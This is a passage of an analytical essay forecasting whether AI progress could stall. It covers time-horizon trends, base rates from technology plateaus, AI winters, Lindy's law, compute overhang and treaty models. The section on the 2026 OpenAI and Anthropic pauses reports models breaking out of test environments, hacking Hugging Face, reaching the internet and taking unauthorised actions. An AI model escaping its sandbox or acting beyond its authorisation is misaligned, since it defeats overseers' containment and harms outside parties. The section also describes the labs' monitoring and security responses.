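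Later results exceeded the single curve's ceiling. Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours in the spring. In November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, that is more than six times the ceiling. METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, but this is unlikely to account for such a large difference.

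The two-component model is harder to judge. Its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so the spring scores could not test it. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months in November, when the model implied growth should have been slowing. This counts against the model, although few frontier systems have appeared since July.

METR's original exponential trend was also too low. Its seven-month doubling time implies growth of about 2.4-fold in nine months, but in a post on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reports that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after it published the trend. The S-curve forecast was too low by a wider margin.

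The later scores do not refute the paper's broader claim that the trend depends on new techniques and would end if they stopped arriving. Someone could add a third S-curve for whatever drove progress in 2026 and fit the new data well. But if forecasters can add a curve after each surprise, the model does little to help them predict when progress will stop.

### Earlier forecasts of levelling-off

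The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, ranks the February paper first in a list of forecasts that expected a trend to flatten too soon. The *World Energy Outlook* is second. It repeatedly predicted that growth in solar power was about to level out, but solar power kept growing at about the same rate. The United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates are third. The UN kept predicting that the decline would slow, but birth rates kept falling at the same pace.

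In each case the forecasters were right that the trend had to end eventually, but wrong about when. Alexander notes that the fall in South Korea's birth rate may have stopped last year. He chose these examples because the forecasts were wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often such forecasts fail. They do show that experts can make the same mistake year after year, because predicting that a trend is about to flatten sounds cautious each time.

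Alexander recommends modelling the process behind a trend. For example, an epidemic slows down as it runs out of people to infect, so someone who knows how many remain can estimate when that will happen. Alexander uses Lindy's law, which predicts how long a trend will last from its age alone, only when nobody understands the process.

Some forecasters of an AI slowdown have said what could cause it. In 2025, Epoch AI pointed to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI and Anthropic had said they could keep increasing the computing they used for it at the current rate for only another year or two, so Epoch thought progress could soon slow. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, and predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 for a similar reason.

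A doubling time of 3.6 months also means tenfold growth a year, so by November 2026 the slowdown had not appeared on METR's measure. The prediction could still come true in 2027. It is more useful than a bend drawn on the trend line by eye, because outsiders can check the proposed cause of the slowdown by estimating how much of developers' computing power goes to reinforcement learning.

### Readings in late 2026

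The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's page for GLM-5 lists its score as 147 and the best score so far as 173. GLM-5 ranked 12th of 156 models when it came out in February and later fell to 83rd of 242. Epoch may have added some older models, but a fall that large suggests developers have released dozens of stronger models. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon, so a halt would be easy to see on the index.

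Progress on the index may be faster than progress in general. Epoch AI looked for a speed-up on several measures and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems that gives models no external tools. Developers had not focused their training on that kind of problem. But Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for this test, so it could have missed a change.

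METR's old tasks took people 16 hours at most, and METR warned against using them to measure longer horizons. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. METR estimated how long people would need for the longest tasks, so any errors in those estimates would affect the new horizons.

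Models did much worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that current AI is weak at such work, but not whether it is improving. A test on which every model gets zero is as uninformative as one on which every model gets full marks, because it cannot register early progress. To measure improvement, METR would need to repeat these tasks with later models, and preferably give partial credit.

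Naam makes the strongest case that benchmarks hide a slowdown. Using Google's and OpenAI's own records, he calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real research tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

Much of this gap could exist without any slowdown. METR timed generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that METR's 80 per cent horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. An error that makes every horizon ten times too long doesn't change the growth rate. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, correcting it would delay every milestone by a year.

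The slow growth that Naam found in OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon from June to October is more relevant. Yet the company's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. Both can be true, because an 80 per cent horizon depends heavily on failures in short tasks. If 15 per cent of the tasks that researchers give to AI are impossible as written, a model needs to succeed on 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such tasks, but the right adjustment is uncertain. Researchers may also give AI harder tasks as it improves. Four months at one company is too short to establish a slowdown, but if the gap keeps widening through 2027, it will be hard to explain by impossible or harder tasks.

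METR has also tried measuring research ability in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person get the same improvement for the same cost. METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made much faster. METR's very uncertain estimate is that human contributors spend about $2,500 on each further 1 per cent improvement. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent. The highest horizon was $3,300, tiny compared with a company's research budget, but the newer models were clearly better than the older ones.

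None of these measures shows a halt. The evidence of rapid growth is strong for work that a program can check and weak for everything else, where few measurements go back far enough to show a trend.

### Released models and hindsight

Many forecasters fit their curves only to models that the public can use. This is safe if companies always take about the same time to release a new model. But if the delay grew from two months to six over a year, the models released that year would reflect only eight months of progress, and the trend would appear to slow by a third even if frontier capability grew at a constant rate. If the delay shrank, progress would appear to speed up.

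Zvi reports that including Anthropic's most recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up in its progress from about 1.7 times to 1.9. But adding unreleased models only for recent months can also mislead, because the delay between training and release then affects only the early part of the trend. A forecaster should date every model the same way, preferably by when its developer finished training it.

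People also tend to choose a curve after seeing the data. With 15 AI models to fit, a forecaster who can choose the type of curve, which models to include and how to measure errors can often get the answer they expected. METR and Ge et al. both fitted S-curves to METR's time horizons but put the inflection point years apart. Forecasters who choose a curve this way typically present one that fits well, with no alternatives and no prediction for the next model.

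The remedy is to write down the competing predictions in advance. Suppose two forecasters both start from a horizon of 40 hours that is currently doubling every 3.6 months. One expects exponential growth and the other a logistic curve with a ceiling of 200 hours. After three months they predict 71 and 68 hours, a difference too small for any current test to detect. After a year they predict about 400 and 160 hours. But a confidence interval as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6 could include both figures, so they would need results from several models to tell which forecast was right.

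## Using the record of other technologies that stopped

METR's time horizons start with a model from 2019 and contain no clear halt, so forecasters can't use them to estimate how often halts happen. Other technologies have much longer records, and many have stalled at least once. Forecasters can use those records to calculate a base rate, which is how often an event happens in a set of similar cases, called the reference class.

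### From a list of plateaus to a yearly rate

AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, published a short survey called *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* in 2023. It covers 11 series of measurements, from the fuel efficiency of farm tractors to the energy of particle accelerators. The series contain 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years.

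On these figures, the technologies spent about 45 per cent of the time on a plateau. But AI is progressing now, so a forecaster instead needs the chance that a period of progress ends in a given year. The series contain about 23 × 20 = 460 years of progress and 18 plateaus, which gives a hazard rate of 3.9 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance that a plateau begins within ten years is 33 per cent. Two of the 18 plateaus, both in particle accelerators, were only slowdowns, and leaving them out lowers the ten-year figure to 30 per cent.

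AI Impacts identified the plateaus by looking at graphs, without a statistical test, and the shortest lasted five years. The list may be missing three-year halts, which would count in many forecasting questions, so the rate could be too low for those questions.

Very fast progress has also stopped abruptly. Lasers raised the highest intensity of artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in the 16 years to 1976, doubling it every six months on average. The record then stayed level for 19 years.

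### Land speed, 1898 to 1997

AI Impacts' series for the land speed record has plateaus of 12, 24 and 27 years, beginning in 1909, 1939 and 1970, which together cover 63 of about 100 years. The record still rose slightly during these plateaus, as John Cobb raised it by about 7 per cent in 1947 and Richard Noble by less than 2 per cent in 1983. Three plateaus began in the other 37 years, so the hazard rate is 8 per cent a year, twice the rate for the whole collection.

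The end date also affects the number of plateaus. The series stops in 1997, when Andy Green set a record of 763 miles per hour. Nobody has beaten it since, so extending the series to 2026 adds a fourth plateau, this one 29 years long.

War explains much of the first plateau. A rule introduced by 1914 also made records harder to set by requiring drivers to average two runs in opposite directions. Cars with aircraft engines raised the record again in the 1920s.

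The Second World War began the next plateau, and the design of the cars probably prolonged it. A car that drives its wheels can push only as hard as its tyres grip the ground, but a jet car doesn't have this limit. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds that the record was rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year just before the second jet car, in 1964, and by 164 miles per hour a year just after it. Officials nearly missed the restart, because the body that governs car racing refused to recognise the first jet record, in 1963, on the grounds that the car had three wheels and did not drive them. Officials agreed only in December 1964 to accept any vehicle that ran on wheels.

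Money and interest probably mattered most after 1970. Record cars need extremely wealthy backers, as Hackaday's *Breaking Land Speed Records With An RC Car* notes. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, which made the task harder but not impossible. Green's car used two jet engines, and jet cars were by then more than thirty years old, so this restart did not need a new method.

### Structure height and airspeed

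After a television mast in North Dakota reached 629 metres in 1963, the record for the tallest structure barely rose until the Burj Khalifa in Dubai reached 830 metres in 2009. Physical limits can't have caused the plateau, since the Burj Khalifa was a third taller than the mast. Broadcasters probably had little reason to pay for a higher one. The plateau also depends on which structures are counted. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights*, Taipei 101 set a record for buildings in 2004, while the record for all structures was still level.

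An earlier jump in height did come from a new method, the iron frame. The Eiffel Tower reached 300 metres in 1889, five years after the Washington Monument set a record of 169 metres. AI Impacts calculates that the jump equalled about 10,000 years of progress at the previous rate.

The official airspeed record for crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines has stood since July 1976, when a Lockheed SR-71 flew at 3,530 kilometres per hour. The X-15 flew twice as fast in 1967, but it had a rocket engine. Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the earlier rise in speed as three or four generations of technology, such as propellers and turbojets, each improving until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The last generation reached its physical limit at about 3,500 kilometres per hour, and nobody was willing to pay for the next.

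AI Impacts takes a similar explanation from a 1981 book by Devendra Sahal. Engineers refine a basic design, which Sahal calls a technological guidepost, until they can't improve it further, and progress stops until someone introduces a new design. If AI's present methods reached such a limit, the length of the halt would depend on whether researchers had an alternative and whether anyone would fund it. Better AI is worth far more money than a faster record car, so a loss of interest is less likely to halt progress in AI than it was in land speed.

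### Correcting for how the list was made

AI Impacts compiled its list to show that progress can stop, so technologies that never stopped were unlikely to be included. Some of the series come from the group's earlier study of sudden jumps in technology, and jumps stand out most after a long flat stretch. Both facts make plateaus look more common than they are.

The size of the error depends on how many steadily improving technologies are missing. Suppose the list omits two series for every one it includes, and each omitted series grew for 40 years without a plateau. Including them would add 880 years of progress and no plateaus, reducing the hazard rate from 3.9 to 1.3 per cent a year and the ten-year chance of a plateau from 33 to 13 per cent. Nobody knows how many series are missing. Some omissions make the estimate too low instead. For example, AI Impacts studied airspeed but left its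 fifty-year stall off the list.

The series also measure narrower things than frontier AI capability. Locomotive pulling power levelled off in 1955, but transport as a whole kept improving. Land speed records depend on a handful of teams, and years can pass without a serious attempt, whereas many AI developers release new models every year. These differences suggest a lower rate of halts for AI than for the technologies on the list.

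AI Impacts (2015) similarly recommends estimating the chance of a sudden jump in AI by starting with how common such jumps are in other technologies, then adjusting for evidence about AI itself.

### The AI winters

AI's own history is the closest comparison. Histories usually describe two "AI winters", from about 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to about 2000, when funding and interest fell sharply.

Before the first AI winter, governments had lost patience with researchers' promises. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill gave Britain's Science Research Council a very pessimistic assessment of AI, and the government stopped supporting AI research at most universities. Large-scale British funding returned ten years later. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA cancelled a speech recognition contract at Carnegie Mellon University in 1974. Research there continued, however,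 and in 1976 the university demonstrated HARPY, the system that came closest to the original goals of DARPA's speech programme.

*There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, disputes that this period was a winter. Haigh cites the membership of SIGART, a society for AI researchers, which rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. According to a summary by TWiT, a podcast network, he explains that a few elite American laboratories lost easy government money while the wider field grew. The rise in membership is only indirect evidence that AI systems kept improving. HARPY is more direct evidence, but only for speech recognition.

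Haigh accepts that the second AI winter happened, and describes it in Communications of the ACM as a two-decade slump. It followed a boom in expert systems, which are programs that apply rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, the specialised computers that ran many of these programs, collapsed because ordinary workstations could do the same work more cheaply. An industry worth half a billion dollars disappeared within about a year. Early expert systems were also expensive to maintain and made absurd mistakes when given unusual cases.

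Other kinds of AI kept improving. Researchers had revived neural networks in the mid-1980s, and Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. A summary of Haigh's account in Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* adds that the loss of faith in the dominant approaches made room for new ideas. Funding stopped in these winters and, in the second, so did the leading method, but neither winter is a clear case of frontier capability halting.

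Since 1955 there have been two AI winters and 52 years outside them, which gives a rate of 3.8 funding collapses per hundred non-winter years, or a 32 per cent chance of at least one over ten years. If Haigh is right that there was only one winter, and it lasted twenty years, the annual rate is 2 per cent and the ten-year chance is 18 per cent. With so few events, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

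The AI winters show that funding for AI can collapse, but a collapse would probably hurt progress more now than it did then. In the 1970s a small group with access to a shared computer could build a leading system, while today's frontier models need billions of dollars' worth of chips.

### Lindy's law

All these rates imply that a trend is as likely to end in its fiftieth year, if it lasts that long, as in its second. Under Lindy's law, the chance falls as the trend ages, and a trend of unknown cause should last, on average, about as long again as it already has.

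In the usual argument, an observer is equally likely to arrive at any moment in a trend's life, so the chance that a trend of age T lasts at least another t years is T/(T + t). Alexander counts the era of scaling from 2019, which makes it seven years old in 2026. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is therefore 7/9, and the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or about 22 per cent.

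This formula makes the median remaining life equal to the trend's age, but the average remaining life is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long technological signals from other civilisations might last, defines the law by the average instead:

E[X − L | X ≥ L] = aL

X is the total lifetime, L is the present age and a is a constant. The equation implies that the chance of surviving to age L falls as L^−(1 + 1/a). If a is 1, so that the average remaining life equals the present age, the chance of survival falls as 1/L², and the chance of ending within two years becomes 1 − (7/9)², or about 40 per cent. Two reasonable versions of the same law thus give estimates that differ almost twofold.

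The start date matters even more:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Ends within 2 years (median version) | Ends within 10 years (median version) | Ends within 2 years (average version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955, AI as a field | 71 | 3% | 12% | 5% |
| 2012, deep learning | 14 | 12.5% | 42% | 23% |
| 2019, scaling | 7 | 22% | 59% | 40% |
| 2022, chatbots | 4 | 33% | 71% | 56% |
| 2024, reasoning models and a faster pace | 2 | 50% | 83% | 75% |

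Each date is defensible. In another essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten), Alexander lists chatbots, step-by-step reasoning and modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, among the landmark discoveries behind today's language models.

A trend can also end without progress halting. Alexander's rule predicts when a trend will change shape, and the change in 2024 was a speed-up. If one change in four were a halt, the 22 per cent chance of a change within two years would imply only a 5.5 per cent chance of a halt.

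### When to replace the rule with knowledge of the inputs

*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticises the same formula, which it calls Gott's rule after the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. The paper shows that the rule assumes a hazard rate of 1/T at age T. A seven-year-old AI trend would therefore have a hazard rate of 14 per cent a year, and a fourteen-year-old trend 7 per cent. The assumption fails badly for people, whose risk of death rises steeply in old age. It would give a 90-year-old an even chance of living to 180. An estimate should take account of any relevant time scale that is known, such as the length of a human life.

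Forecasters know several such time scales for AI. Chip factories take years to build, so for the next few years the planned supply of chips is a better guide to whether progress will continue than the age of the trend. Someone who uses Lindy's law to put the chance of a halt by 2028 at 22 per cent should explain what would prevent the new chips from arriving or from improving the models.

Knowing a trend's inputs can also raise the estimated chance that it will stop. Lindy's law would imply a fair chance that Anthropic's spending keeps growing fourfold a year, but the company could not afford that growth for much longer.

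Other parts of the process are much less well understood. Alexander points out that nobody knows how long researchers will keep finding ways around data shortages, or why larger models keep getting better. A base rate deserves more weight on those questions, and on the years after about 2031, for which developers and chip makers have made few firm plans.

### Choosing the class that gives the wanted answer

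A forecaster who expects AI progress to halt can cite land speed, whose hazard rate gives a 57 per cent chance of a plateau within ten years, while one who expects it to continue can cite computing power per dollar, which has grown for about six decades. The computing example is weaker than it looks. Even at a hazard rate of 4 per cent a year, 9 per cent of technologies would go sixty years without a plateau, so someone who searches for a long unbroken run will usually find one.

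One sign of this error is that a forecaster relies on a single reference class or start date without justifying the choice. Another is that the forecaster changes what the class measures, for instance by counting funding collapses and then presenting the result as the chance that capability will stop rising.

The best protection is to write down several reference classes before calculating anything, and to say what each shares with AI. Land speed records also depend on expensive machines, but without the commercial demand that AI has. The AI winters come from the same field, but they measure funding. AI Impacts' whole collection is broader than either and suffers from selection. It gives a rate of 1.3 to 3.9 per cent a year, depending on whether the example correction for selection is applied, and the rates of funding collapse fall inside that range. A starting estimate of 1 to 4 per cent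 a year, or roughly 10 to 34 per cent over ten years, is therefore easier to defend than any single figure. The lower half of that range seems more likely for a halt in frontier capability, because capability kept rising in at least some fields during both winters.

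## Judging how long a halt would last and whether capability could be lost

The starting rate of 1 to 4 per cent a year is an estimate of how often progress might stop, so the length of a halt has to be estimated separately. The plateaus in AI Impacts' collection averaged 21 years, but the cause of a halt is a better guide to its length than any average. For example, a company can end its own pause within a day, while a country that loses its chip factories needs years to replace them. If people also lost the knowledge of how to build AI, capability could fall.

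### Causes outside the technology

The table lists six possible causes of a halt that, unlike ceilings and shortages, would come from outside AI development. The last column gives the likelihood that each cause occurs. This is higher than the likelihood that it halts progress, because most crashes and wars would leave at least one frontier developer working.

| Cause | Precedent | Duration | Likelihood of the cause |
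|---|---|---|---|
| A company's pause | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | 11 days to at least six weeks | Four between July and November 2026 |
| An agreement between states | Moratorium on nuclear tests, 1958–61 | 34 months | No reliable estimate |
| A financial crash | World chip sales after 2000 | Four years to regain the peak | About 5% a year |
| A war that cuts chip supply | West German industry after 1945 | Five years to regain the pre-war level | About 1% a year |
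| Social collapse | Loss of writing in Greece after about 1200 BC | About 400 years | 0.1–0.3% a year for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity |
| Long population decline | None worldwide in modern times | Generations | Likely, but only from the 2080s |

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty or inspections. The moratorium delayed tests but did little to stop weapons designers from working. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. Within about two months, the Soviet Union had exploded dozens of devices, including the largest bomb ever tested.

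The closest precedent for a crash is the chip industry's slump in 2001. World chip sales fell from $204 billion in 2000 to $139 billion in 2001, and didn't pass their old peak until 2004. Yet Intel introduced two new generations of manufacturing technology in those years, so the best processors kept improving. American share prices have fallen by more than 45 per cent five times since 1929, which implies a 5 per cent chance of such a fall each year. A similar crash would probably hurt AI more than it hurt processors, because frontier developers now spend so much. But it would cause a long halt only if investors stayed away for years while cheap second-hand chips were on sale.

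The estimate for war, just over 1 per cent a year, is very rough because it rests on a single war between the United States and China, in Korea, in the 81 years since 1945. A war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its chips, would do the most damage to AI, and a blockade could cut off the supply without any fighting. West German industry passed its 1936 output in 1950, five years after the Second World War ended, with foreign aid and a workforce that still had its skills. New chip factories also take about five years to build, and existing chips would keep running in the meantime.

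The rates for social collapse come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record in earlier contests, gave a 9 per cent chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median expert gave 20 per cent. Even a catastrophe on that scale need not destroy a technology. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people around 1350, and Gutenberg was printing books in Mainz a century later. The collapse of institutions can do more lasting harm. In Greece, only palace clerks seem to have used the Linear B script, and after the palaces fell around 1200 BC, Greeks did not write again for about 400 years.

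Population decline works much more slowly. The United Nations projected in 2024 that world population would peak in the mid-2080s. Charles Jones, whose growth equation underlies the models of AI-run research, showed in 2022 that a shrinking population could gradually end progress. If the number of researchers falls by 1 per cent a year for ever, all future research equals only about 100 years of work by today's number of researchers, so knowledge approaches a fixed level. AI that did research itself would remove this limit, so population matters mainly if AI has already stalled for some other reason.

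### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then checked each workload before letting it resume. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.

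OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold on 18 August and restarted ten days later. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued throughout. Other research and work on products for customers also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Anthropic's summer pause was also partial. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that it came after AI agents under test took unauthorised actions on the internet. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused reinforcement learning in high-risk environments for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed most of this work, according to *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026), an article on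 the Russian technology site iXBT. Some environments stayed closed until staff could review them or improve the software that monitors for dangerous actions.

OpenAI's second pause, in September, was shorter but covered more. The company stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days from 20 September, the day a research model reached the internet. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account that the agents found unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed. It also scrapped a planned release, GPT-6.1 Astra, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra,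 came out on 17 November.

The fourth pause is still under way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic, which he heads, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and to make its behaviour more reliable. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale research continues and will make up part of the lost time. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following.

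Outsiders cannot verify the delay. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company released new models on 9 November as usual. The author still believes Anthropic moved something, because it had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026) adds that Anthropic warned investors such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

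In early December 2026, OpenAI has resumed training, and Anthropic has not yet started its next large training run. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. He wants laws that slow development. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. These positions make further slowdowns more likely, but neither company plans a general halt.

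None of the four pauses would count as a halt of even one year. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that stops alone can soon no longer hold the frontier still. The pauses did add lasting overhead. OpenAI now trains and tests its frontier models in offline environments, as described in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It also estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors, so the same chips can do only 83 per cent (1/1.2) as much monitored work. But if effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year, the company makes up that loss in about 27 days.

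### Compute overhang

Developers can keep buying chips while they are not allowed to train new models. At the rates that Genewein and colleagues give for hardware and investment, computing capacity grows 3.75-fold a year, so after a two-year halt in training, work would resume with 3.75² = 14 times as much computing. The size of the overhang depends on what caused the halt:

| What happens to chip buying during a two-year halt | Computing when work resumes |
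|---|---|
| Capacity grows 3.75-fold a year | 14 times the starting amount |
| Capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, as it has since 2024 | 6 times |
| Spending on chips levels off | 4 times |
| Nobody gets new chips, and 9% of the old ones fail each year | 0.8 times |

An overhang shortens the delay that a halt causes. Suppose a two-year ban stops both training and research on algorithms, but chip buying continues at the fastest rate in the table. Developers then return with a 14-fold gain in effective compute. Without the ban, it would have grown 11.25² = 127-fold, so they are short by a factor of nine. At 11.25-fold growth a year, that puts them only about 11 months behind the old path. If researchers had kept improving algorithms on small models at the usual pace, developers would return to that path as soon as they had trained a new large model.

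This calculation probably exaggerates the catch-up. Investors have less reason to pay for chips when no better model is coming, although companies could use many of them to serve customers with existing models. More computing may also speed up research less than proportionally. If the pace of research rises with the square root of computing, 14 times the chips would make it less than four times as fast. Large training runs also take months, so the gains would not appear as soon as a ban ended.

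### How growing compute wears down an agreement

Chips that accumulate during a halt also make the halt harder to sustain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to stop improving frontier AI while continuing safety research. Either could secretly break the agreement, so each is safe only if it can discover a secret advance and respond before the other gains a decisive lead. Gan calls the time available for this the response window.

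One country starts six months behind. If F is the leader's capability, B the follower's and R the follower's own research, the follower advances each month at the rate:

dB/dt = R + 0.106 × (F − B)

The second term represents what the follower learns from the leader's work. It closes about a tenth of the gap each month, so its contribution shrinks as the gap narrows. At the start, it supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops alone, the follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. On these numbers, a leading country could halt progress at the frontier by itself for about a year.

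If both countries pause AI development, the gap between them stays the same, but the follower's computing power keeps growing. Gan assumes that computing doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. A follower that cheated from the first day of the pause would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier, while one that started after two years would need only 5.74 months. The longer the pause lasts, the sooner the leader has to detect cheating, which takes more inspectors and monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement once the leader has less than 6.89 months to respond, which happens in month 18.9.

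The agreement would last longer if both sides also did matched safety research that the other could verify, which would keep cooperation worthwhile until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind but with as much computing as the leader would need 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

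Gan describes these numbers as illustrations, and several come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumes values for each country's gains and fixes the leader's response window at 12 months. If that window shrank too, the agreement could fail sooner. Even when cooperation is worthwhile, a race between the two countries remains a stable outcome in the model, so they might never sign.

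The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. Plan A, the same group's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, includes a pause from 2035 to 2040, which at 60 months is nearly twice the longest duration above. An agreement that also froze each side's stock of chips would stop the follower's research capacity from growing, which is what shrinks the window in Gan's model. Inspectors would then have to find hidden chips and factories as well as secret training runs.

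### What it would take to lose capability

In all these cases, people keep the AI systems they already have. A reversal requires losing something those systems depend on, and some of their components are much easier to copy than others.

| Component | How people copy it | How fast it decays | What rebuilding takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Exact digital copies | Hardly at all if someone maintains the copies | A new training run |
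| Code and published methods | Exact digital copies | Over years, as other software and chips change | Weeks to months of programming |
| Tacit know-how | Working with people who have it | Over years, as people leave or forget | Years of trial and error |
| Chips | Manufacturing new ones | Over years to decades | A working factory |
| Chip factories | Building another with the same suppliers | Quickly without spare parts and servicing | Four to five years, or decades if the suppliers have gone too |

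A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive. The storage company Backblaze reported that 1.57 per cent of its drives failed in 2024. If someone keeps copies on three drives in different places and restores any lost copy at the end of each year, and the drives fail independently at that rate, the chance of losing all three copies in a given year is about four in a million. Accidental decay is therefore a minor threat to a model that someone wants to keep.

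Secrecy makes capability easier to lose. Companies restrict access to their best weights to prevent theft, which also limits the number of people who could rescue them if the company failed. In 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but that promise does not cover what happens afterward. Even so, losing one company's best model would set the frontier back only to its closest rival's, probably by a few months. A bigger reversal would require several developers to lose their models at the same time, or governments to forbid their use and enforce the ban.

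Code survives copying just as well, but it depends on other software that keeps changing. In 2019, João Felipe Pimentel and his colleagues tried to run a large collection of public Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine code with its results. Only 24 per cent ran without errors, and 4 per cent gave the original results. Many of the notebooks were casual projects, and a skilled programmer could have repaired many of those that failed. Rebuilding a model from published methods can get cheaper with time. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced the largest version of GPT-2, a leading model of 2019, in 24 hours for $672. Nobody could reproduce the newest models this way, because their developers no longer publish the methods in enough detail.

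Tacit know-how is skill that people cannot fully write down, such as recognising early that a training run is going wrong. No one has measured how fast AI researchers lose it, but the economist Lanier Benkard estimated a similar loss in aircraft manufacturing. He found that Lockheed, while producing its TriStar airliner, lost about 39 per cent of its accumulated production experience each year, partly because workers left. At that rate, 37 per cent would remain after a two-year halt and 8 per cent after five years. AI teams should lose know-how more slowly, because they keep better digital records than an assembly line does and could go on practising with small models.

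Factories are the hardest component to replace. The most advanced ones need machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. ASML delivered its first prototypes in 2006, but chip makers did not use the technology for mass production until about 2019. If a factory were destroyed but ASML and its thousands of suppliers survived, replacing it would take years. If the suppliers were lost too, engineers might have to repeat much of the work of developing the machines.

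### A chip fleet that nobody replaces

Suppose the world stops making AI chips and wants to keep existing models running. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) provides data for estimating how quickly the remaining chips would fail. It reports that faulty chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, which is equivalent to faults in about 9 per cent of chips a year. Technicians can repair or restart some of them, so the permanent loss might be nearer 3 per cent a year.

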